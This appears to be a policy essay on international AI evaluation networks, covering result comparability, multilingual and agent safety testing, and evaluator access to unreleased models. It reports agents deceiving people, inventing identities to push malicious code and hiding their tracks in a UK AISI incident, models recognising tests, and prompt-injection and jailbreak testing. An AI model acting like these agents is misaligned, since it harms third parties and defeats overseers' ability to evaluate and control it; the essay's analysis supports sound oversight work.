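In an interview for РИА Новости's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), IAEA director general Rafael Grossi doubted that anyone could govern everything happening in AI in Russia, China and the United States together. He preferred to work with the leading companies on minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom. But Rosatom is a state company, and the Russian government has its own agreement with the IAEA, while private AI developers are not backed by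 any such agreement.

### Borrowing parts from several bodies

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI stress the idea's limits, citing the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. Hatz still defends the comparison, because researchers often use it for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike. They use it to describe rivalry between great powers, to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and to draw warnings from past failures such as the Baruch Plan.

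This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show which parts of the IAEA would work for AI. Many of the reviewed works argue that no single institution should serve as the template, and several propose combining functions from different ones. Ho and colleagues, for example, sketch four separate institutions, including a scientific commission like the IPCC and a standards body that might also monitor compliance.

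An American company and a largely Chinese group of experts have taken a similar approach. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) concludes that governments should ask which functions AI governance needs rather than which existing institution it most resembles. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), co-led from Beijing and Cambridge, draws on the IAEA for inspections combined with technical help, the IPCC for scientific assessment and the World Trade Organization for settling disputes. Microsoft expects a web of overlapping institutions to govern AI, while the conference's report proposes a system centred on the United Nations.

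Microsoft's case studies also cover civil aviation, particle physics and finance, but not Codex. This is a significant gap because Codex relies on companies' own data, as AI institutes will have to.

Combining functions from the three bodies makes sense, but each function depends on incentives that are harder to copy than rules. States let in nuclear inspectors, and pesticide makers hand over their studies, because both gain from it. If an AI network copied the inspection rules and data requests without offering anything in return, companies and governments could ignore them.

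### What would members get in return?

Market access is probably the best incentive the network can offer companies. They do not want to give a dozen governments slightly different versions of the same information, so an evaluation that every member accepted would save them time and money. They would save only where a government would otherwise require its own test. The EU can do that under its AI Act, but cooperating would save companies nothing in member countries that require nothing from them.

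Governments could also use market access to put pressure on each other. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might restrict imports of AI from countries without an international certificate, just as they keep out flights from countries that do not meet aviation standards. Belfield would go further and let countries import advanced chips only if they accepted oversight.

That could persuade a country that needs chips and cannot make them. It gives the United States little reason to accept inspection, because the United States already controls much of the chip supply. China would probably see the same flaw that the Soviet Union saw in the Baruch Plan. The World Internet Conference report already argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate.

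**Technical help** suits countries with small institutes or none. The IAEA both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, and an AI body could similarly offer training, computing power or access to models. Ho and colleagues warn that access alone may do little for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use it, and that sharing powerful models could spread dangerous abilities.

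Governments also have something to offer developers. Government testers bring classified knowledge, and Belfield expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies to protect their model weights from foreign states. This may explain why some developers already give the UK institute early access voluntarily. But this benefit comes from one government, and the other members of the Network would have to offer something of their own.

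Shared warnings would be useful to every member, including the most powerful. If one institute discovers that a new model can find flaws in banking software, the others need to know before criminals do. A warning service would fit the pattern Grossi described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*, where he argued that international bodies tend to work well, even under political pressure, when they have a clear mandate and provide a service that states need, as those for aviation and shipping do.

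Members might receive warnings without supplying any. The Network could reserve early details for members that contribute, but it could hardly refuse to warn a non-contributing country about an urgent danger.

**Mutual reassurance** matters most to rivals at the frontier. Each might slow down or take more care if it knew the other was doing the same. But inspectors can reassure rivals only by checking that a promise is being kept. The NPT contains such a promise, but the Network's members have made no comparable one about AI. China, whose promise would matter most to the United States, is not a member.

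## How can institutes in different countries make their results comparable?

Members can rely on each other's results only if a score from Singapore means the same as a score from London. In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same primary-school maths problems but got different scores. The model got 96.4% right in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's.

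The teams exchanged their code and the model's full answers to find out why their results differed, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Their programs differed in how they extracted the final answer from the model's working and in how much they let the model write. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% without any change to the model.

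The three institutes also gave the model a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions. The British institute used basic instructions, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore's institute added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American institute told the model to reason step by step, spent longer refining its instructions, and got 82.7. None of the institutes had made a mistake this time. The British score is closer to what a casual user would see, while the American one is nearer the best the model can do.

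Competent institutes can differ in at least seven ways:

- Prompts: the reading scores differed largely because the instructions did.
- Tools: an agent, which is a model that uses other software to carry out a task in steps, may depend on a program that only one institute provides.
- Computing budget: a limit on time, text or attempts can stop a model before it finishes.
- Language: safeguards that work in English may fail in Telugu.
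- Grader: many institutes use a second model to mark the answers, and it may be more lenient than a person.
- Number of tasks: luck can shift the score on a short test by several points.
- Capability elicitation: a team that spends a month adjusting the set-up will usually get more out of a model than a team that spends a day.

### Luck and settings

Suppose one institute finds that a model completes 52% of 200 hacking tasks. Another institute uses a different 200 tasks of the same kind and finds 61%. Each score has a standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from the luck of which tasks the institute happened to pick:

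*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

Here *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. The formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the first institute and 3.4 for the second. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is √(3.5² + 3.4²), or about 4.9 points.

The gap of nine points is therefore 1.8 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets of tasks, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance. With 800 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 2.5 points, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 comparisons.

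The institutes could also compare their results more precisely by using the same 200 tasks. Suppose the model solved 24 tasks only at the second institute and six only at the first, with the same outcome at both on the other 170. The gap is still nine points, but its standard error falls to 2.7 points because neither institute could have drawn a harder set of tasks by chance.

Running more tasks does not explain a gap caused by different settings. Suppose the second institute let the model work for twice as long, and the extra time raised its score by nine points. With 8,000 tasks each, the standard error of the gap would be 0.8, and the gap would still be nine points. The institutes would be more certain that their scores differed, without knowing why. Singapore's low maths score was a problem of this kind, and the teams solved it by reading code.

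### Ten languages and a lenient grader

The maths and reading tests were part of the first of three joint testing exercises by the Network's members.

| | November 2024 | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Singapore, UK, EU, Australia; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Also took part | Other members discussed the results | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Canada, Japan, Kenya |
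| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed agents for fraud and data leaks; two unnamed open models for hacking |
| Languages | 14 in one test of general knowledge | Ten | Nine |
| Tasks | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 risky prompts per language; hacking tests | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking puzzles |

The second exercise tested whether two models' safeguards hold up outside English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. Other languages mostly scored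 slightly below English, within about 10 to 15 points. On privacy, though, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about eight points for one model and 14 for the other.

Machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct it. Even an accurately translated question may not test the same thing in another country. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer there broke no law. The same problem could affect tests of more dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that the same answer may be low-risk in one country and dangerous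 in another, depending on factors such as local infrastructure.

The automated grader was a bigger problem. It disagreed with human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. It often passed responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful detail. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and added legal cautions. The grader passed the response, but the human marker thought it encouraged the user.

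The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary, found such errors especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Limited training data can't be the whole explanation, since Japanese had the highest rate. An 18.9% disagreement is larger than most of the gaps between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so a comparison based on the grader alone would have been of little use.

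The members learned from their first exercise. For the hacking tests, which the British ran, they agreed on the prompts in advance and then spent less time working out why results differed.

### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents on openly criminal requests, ordinary requests where a file or web page contained hidden malicious instructions, and ordinary requests that needed some care. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger agent behaved acceptably in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%.

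Many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The larger agent passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of only 1.7 standard errors when treating the two sets of 156 tasks as separate samples. The French team also warned that an overall pass rate is very hard to interpret, because refusing counts as a pass on criminal tasks but a failure on ordinary ones.

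Tests of agents are harder to translate because agents use software. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the program the agent searches, the search fails. Members also followed different local coding habits. The Canadians left tool names in English in the Farsi tasks, while the Singaporeans adapted the Hindi tasks by replacing M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money.

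A failure of ability can also look like good behaviour. Both agents coped better with hidden malicious instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were worse at following the Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

This time two models served as graders. The better one disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the graders classed this as harmless. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human markers, so an institute cannot correct for the error by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score. The human markers also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without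 removing the name.

For the hacking puzzles, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office each ran the same two models, then changed one setting at a time. (The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the first results to July 2025, six months before the full paper.) The choice of puzzles mattered most. Model E solved about 67% of an easier set called Intercode and about 10% of Cybench, a professional-level set. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Doubling the text limit barely helped, though Seah and colleagues caution that stronger models might make better use of the extra text. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's performance but not Model F's. The paper's closing summary swaps the two models.

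Faults in the test itself were a bigger problem. The instructions for one puzzle were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but its real name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Some of these puzzles could still be solved another way, but the faults probably lowered the two models' scores by different amounts.

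Scores also depend on the number of attempts and how institutes combine them. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some but not all of its ten attempts. An institute that counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds will report a much higher score from the same results than one that averages all ten.

### One test, two sets of software

In June 2026 the South Korean and Singaporean institutes tried something closer to a laboratory comparison. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office tasks, six from each institute. In one, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company without revealing that its own side is thinking of suing. Both institutes ran all 12 tasks ten times on the same three models, with the same grader and marking criteria, but each built its own testing software.

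On Singapore's six tasks, Model B was fully correct and fully safe in 35 of 60 runs at the Singaporean institute but 21 of 60 at the Korean one. Each of the other two models did about equally well at both institutes, with 10 such runs in Singapore and 9 in Korea for Model A, and 14 and 16 for Model C. Model B ranked first for both accuracy and safety in Singapore's results, but Model A was the most accurate overall in Korea's.

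Luck may explain part of this, since 60 runs of six tasks give less information than 60 different tasks would. The software also differed in several ways. Korea connected its agents to some live services where Singapore used imitations, and the two countries handled the simulated customer differently. Nobody knows whether 35 or 21 is the better estimate.

The grading, at least, had improved a great deal. People who checked a sample agreed with the grader on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The institutes had broken each task into narrow factual questions, such as whether any email contained an access key, whereas earlier tests might have asked whether it contained "sensitive information". Narrow questions are tedious to write, but they remove most of the subjectivity from grading.

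### What the Network's guidance covers

*Best Practice*, which members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, addresses many of these faults. It builds on a draft from the US centre, which should make it easier for Washington to accept. NIST had said in February that the members' emerging consensus reflected much of the centre's work.

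Evaluators should first define exactly what they want to measure and what they are leaving out. If the ability they want to measure has several parts, they should measure each one separately.

Institutes should then score every model with the same criteria and the same graders. Prompts and settings can vary, because an evaluator who wants to know what each model can do at its best may have to prompt each one differently. The three reading scores from 2024 were all acceptable by this standard, as long as nobody presented them as the same measurement.

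Evaluators should record every change they make during elicitation, the reason for it and its effect. They should also adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This is good practice, but it uses up tasks quickly. An institute with 200 tasks would have about 50 for the final score. If both institutes in the earlier example did this, the standard error of the difference would be about ten points, and a nine-point gap would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

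Evaluators who use an automated grader should check it against human judgement on a representative sample. They should also keep full logs and record which company hosted the model, because a host may run it in a degraded form. Comparing a few early results with published scores can reveal this.

The guidance covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their abilities, and is written for evaluators who use existing tests. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how a model tends to behave, expert assessments and trials of whether a model helps people do harm. Ministers need these tests most, and the members' own exercises on safeguards and agents showed how hard it is to get consistent results from them.

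It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so two institutes that agree on a score could still give their governments opposite advice.

### When the model notices the test

Even if institutes agreed perfectly on method, their results would not be comparable if a model behaved differently at each one. In the English tasks of the third exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases in which the larger agent seemed to know it was in a simulation, and at least five in which the smaller one did. One agent made up an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, describing this as a simulation. In the Korean and Singaporean test, an agent that could not open a flight-booking site decided it was in a demonstration, invented a reservation and added the flights to a calendar.

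Such remarks were rare, and in the Korean and Singaporean test they came up in only one of the 12 tasks. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the Network's guidance treats measuring this unspoken awareness as an unsolved research problem.

Suppose a model never misbehaves in tasks it recognises as tests, but misbehaves in 20% of the others. If it recognises 10% of one institute's tasks and 40% of another's, the first institute will report misbehaviour in 18% of tasks and the second in 12%. The model will look safer at the second institute only because the test there is less realistic. Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe, as in the false identity case, where the agent may have gone ahead because it thought nothing was at stake.

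Standardisation could hide errors that arise when a model recognises that it is being tested. If every institute used the same artificial test environment, the model might recognise it everywhere, and all the institutes would get the same wrong result. The Network asks evaluators to report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses and discuss how it might affect the result. For important findings, they should also repeat part of the test in a more realistic setting to see whether the score changes.

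### Five additions, and what they would cost

**A shared reference model** would catch the simplest errors. Before testing anything new, each institute would run the same openly available model, in a fixed version, on the same tasks. If its score was six points below everyone else's, it would know to look for a fault in its own software, as Singapore did in 2024. This would mostly take computing time, plus staff time to trace any differences. The members would also have to replace the model as it became outdated, and temporarily run the old and new ones side by side. They would need more than one reference model, because the Korean and Singaporean institutes got nearly the same results on two models but very different results on a third. If they had compared results on only one of the first two, they would have missed that difference.

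**Proficiency tests** would check each institute against a known answer, like those the IAEA sets its laboratories. Nobody knows a model's true ability, but an organiser could make test material that does have a right answer:

- To check grading, it could send every institute the same few hundred transcripts, already marked by a panel of experts.
- To check the software, it could supply a simple program that plays back correct solutions to exactly 60 of 100 tasks. An institute that reports 55 has a fault somewhere.
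- To check elicitation, it could train a model to conceal a skill unless the prompt takes a certain form, and see which institutes find it.

Expert marking in ten languages would be expensive, and the organiser would need new material for each round. Some institutes would do badly and might not want the others to know. A pass would show that an institute can run and mark a test properly, but not that the test measures anything important.

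Keeping test tasks secret would help keep their answers out of models' training data. Good tasks take specialists a long time to write, and they lose their value if they leak. Secrecy also means fewer people will notice mistakes such as a misnamed file, so a second institute should try out every task before anyone relies on it.

Replication by a second institute is the best check on a surprising result. The second institute should first rerun the test with the original software, which exposes mistakes in how the first institute ran it. It should then repeat the test with its own software, which shows how far the result depends on the set-up.

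Replication roughly doubles the computing bill. In the third exercise, the basic hacking test allowed ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. Testing two models could therefore use up to about six billion tokens, not counting runs with different settings. Replication also takes time that institutes may not have just before a model's release.

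Many members could not currently repeat another institute's tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya marked responses in the second exercise and wrote fraud tasks for the third, but there is no record that it ran a model in either. The Network could pay for computing so that more members can repeat a test, or accept that a few well-funded institutes will check one another. Paying for computing is better, because a result that only rich countries can check will be less convincing elsewhere.

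Members should save full replication for results that could change a decision. According to the AI Security Institute, the French institute has proposed a similar way to handle limited resources, in which testers work out which decision a test will inform, start with a light version, and go deeper only if that finds something.

**A common scale for confidence** would help ministers judge how far to trust a result, much as the IPCC's terms do for climate findings. An institute might report high confidence only if a second institute had reached the same result with its own software, people had checked the grading, and a more realistic version of the test had not changed the score. A result from a single run at one institute would get low confidence. The Korean and Singaporean institutes both found that agents often mishandle private data, but they disagreed on how the three models ranked, so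 the finding about private data would get a much higher confidence rating than either ranking.

The confidence scale would cost little, but developers would dispute any label that made a bad result look certain. Governments might also treat "low confidence" as permission to do nothing. Institutes should therefore report their confidence separately from the harm that would follow if they were right, because an early warning about a dangerous model will nearly always begin with one test at one institute and so carry low confidence.

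## How can institutes get access to unreleased models and company secrets?

Institutes will learn most about new dangers from unreleased models, but they can get access to these only if the developer consents or a law compels it. They also have to decide what kind of access to request, which can range from a customer's account to working in the company's offices.

### Six levels of access

With **ordinary use**, an evaluator sends prompts to the model as a customer would. This is enough to test the public safeguards and compare the model with its rivals. It is a poor way to measure dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one.

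**Use with the safety filters off** avoids that problem because the evaluator can measure what the model would do for someone who defeated the filters or stole the model. Even then, a test with a small computing budget can greatly understate the model's abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK institute test of hacking ability in which a tenfold increase in the text limit raised performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit.

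The third level is **access to the model's reasoning**. Most frontier models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text can show whether a model was holding back or suspected a test. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might stop its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so an evaluator who saw only its answers would have missed any sign that it thought it was in a safety test. OpenAI reports that the reasoning showed at least moderate signs of this in 52% of these samples, against none in a comparison set without the threat.

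**Further training** lets an evaluator teach the model from extra examples. If a few hundred correct answers make a weak model good at chemistry, the model probably had the ability already. The evaluator can also use this method to test how easily a criminal could train the safeguards away. The company can run the training on its own computers, so the evaluator doesn't need a copy of the model.

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can study its internal activity as it answers. They might look for a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Companies guard the weights closely because they are what a thief would most want.

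Evaluators need access to **internal documents and staff** to answer questions that no test of a finished model can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that a model may do harm inside the company long before its release, and that the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

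An evaluator can interview staff without having access to the model's weights, so a company may grant a later level of access and refuse an earlier one. Timing matters at every level. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given some outside testers early versions of its models before release, but getting a model a few days before launch leaves little time for testers to find problems or for the company to fix them.

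### What each government can demand

The UK institute relies on goodwill for access to unreleased models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The institute regained access after 17 days. It had no legal remedy in the meantime, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it one.

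In August 2024 NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to let the US centre test their major new models before and after release. These agreements are also voluntary, but the September episode suggests that American companies find it hard to refuse their own government. A request from the British institute carries less weight, however good its scientists are.

Only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to grant access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents don't settle whether it complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since 2 August 2026, it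 has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access.

In return, Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, keep what they receive secure, and request only data that is strictly necessary. The last requirement is very similar to the IAEA's rule about requesting the minimum.

The EU's power has a large gap, however, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer could therefore use a very capable model for months to help build the next one, and the AI Office might have no right to test it.

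The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading American companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on auditors instead of government testers. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check against. The accord is voluntary and gives foreign institutes no right of access.

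### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already have more access than most governments. In February and March 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

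The Hugging Face attack increased the pressure for more access. In September Anthropic promised to bring evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to METR. Six METR employees got company equipment and desks, and they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

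OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) describes what each will do in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research describes the terms of its own agreement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
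|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI: six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
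| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims a general veto. Anthropic says it cannot block METR's findings, but it decides which passages fall into the categories it can redact. Apollo says OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lets the company request publication delays. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable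 for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, provided the delay has a fixed end.

The ban on publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models amounts to a veto over part of Transluce's work. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it finds something alarming in one, it can tell OpenAI's executives and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report, but it can't tell the public.

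Redaction can do a lot of damage even without a veto. From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

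Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in the preset categories it announced in October. But METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, which the public can't do with most IAEA conclusions.

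METR's access let it raise a disagreement that outsiders could not have raised. Anthropic had given METR the private version of its August risk report and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

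OpenAI's scheme has drawn more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If someone outside a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with doubts about a model would probably keep quiet under this rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

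The companies also choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. State institutes have an advantage because taxpayers already pay for them and their staff don't need a developer's next contract.

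### The UK institute's incident of July 2026

Companies need something in return for access, above all evaluators who can keep a powerful model under control. Even the best-funded institute has had trouble with this.

On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had tried to put malicious code into a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, they ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

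The agents had been working on a hacking puzzle in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run the test 122 times on seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although one agent carried out most of the actions in a sustained campaign.

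That agent researched the software project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the puzzle, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

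AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that the puzzle had no legitimate solution. This can't fully explain the misconduct, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and the test had no live monitoring. The misconduct had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed.

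AISI says it will now require staff to justify internet access each time. It is building finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It is also searching past tests for similar behaviour, and planned an outside review by METR. The institute was testing the newest models by October, so the incident had not ended the developers' cooperation.

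Private evaluators have made similar mistakes. OpenAI described a test by the security firm Irregular in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

These cases are a good reason to set security conditions for institutes, but only a weak reason to deny them access. Developers' own tests have gone wrong too, and AISI published an unflattering account of its error. But AISI took three days to notice the error despite being well staffed, and some members of the Network have far fewer people. A developer can fairly refuse to send a model with its filters off to an institute that cannot monitor its tests live. Tighter controls also have a drawback, because a model that cannot reach anything outside the test environment is more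 likely to recognise that it is being tested.

### Managed access for AI

The centrifuge inspectors got into the hall because both sides had agreed what they needed to find out. An AI institute could use the same approach to test a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a nerve agent. Here both sides have secrets, because the company wants to protect its weights and the government wants to protect its questions. A visit might go like this:

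1. The institute and the company agree on the question in writing, including the computing budget and what score would count as a warning.
2. The company records a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them.
3. Government staff with security clearance bring the test questions to the company's premises on a sealed computer. The company can object to a named person for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest, but it can't keep refusing.
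4. The model runs on the company's machines in an isolated room. The company keeps no copy of the questions, and the evaluators cannot copy the weights.
5. The evaluators leave with the scores and a set of transcripts that both sides have checked for secrets. The full record stays on site under two seals, in case somebody disputes the result.
6. After release, the institute can check that the model on sale has the same fingerprint, or ask what changed.

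The fingerprint works like the "mailbox" at a nuclear plant, because the company commits to one version before it knows the result. Sealing the questions is just as important, because a company that kept them could train its next model to refuse only those questions.

This would work well for a narrow question, such as whether a model can do a particular task, but badly for whether it deceives its users, because evaluators can't specify in advance everything they might need to look at. To study deception, they need something closer to METR's arrangement at OpenAI, in which METR sets its own priorities within one training run and can change course as it learns more.

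Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme while they checked the agreed places, which shows the danger of relying on agreed questions alone. A company could similarly offer one model for testing and hide a stronger one, so evaluators need a right to ask what else exists. Transluce has a weak but useful version of this right. It can request more access during its visit, and will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

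### Should access be voluntary?

Evaluators have so far learned the most about AI companies' inner workings through voluntary access, which has let them read models' raw reasoning, interview staff and test models with the filters off. Developers can agree to a new kind of test in weeks, whereas a legislature would need years and might require the wrong tests. Under a legal mandate, staff who expect a regulator to read their messages also write fewer of them, and lawyers answer the questions that engineers used to answer. An evaluator trying to learn about unfamiliar dangers quickly may well find a company's trust more useful than legal powers.

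The case for compulsory access is that a company can withdraw voluntary access when it matters most. The UK institute lost its access for 17 days because of a political request unrelated to the quality of its work. A developer with something to hide can refuse an evaluation, narrow its scope or choose a more lenient evaluator, and the least careful developers are the least likely to volunteer. Openness also takes time and puts a company's secrets at risk, so companies that cooperate put themselves at a disadvantage. Japan and the European Community made the same complaint about nuclear inspections in 1967. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

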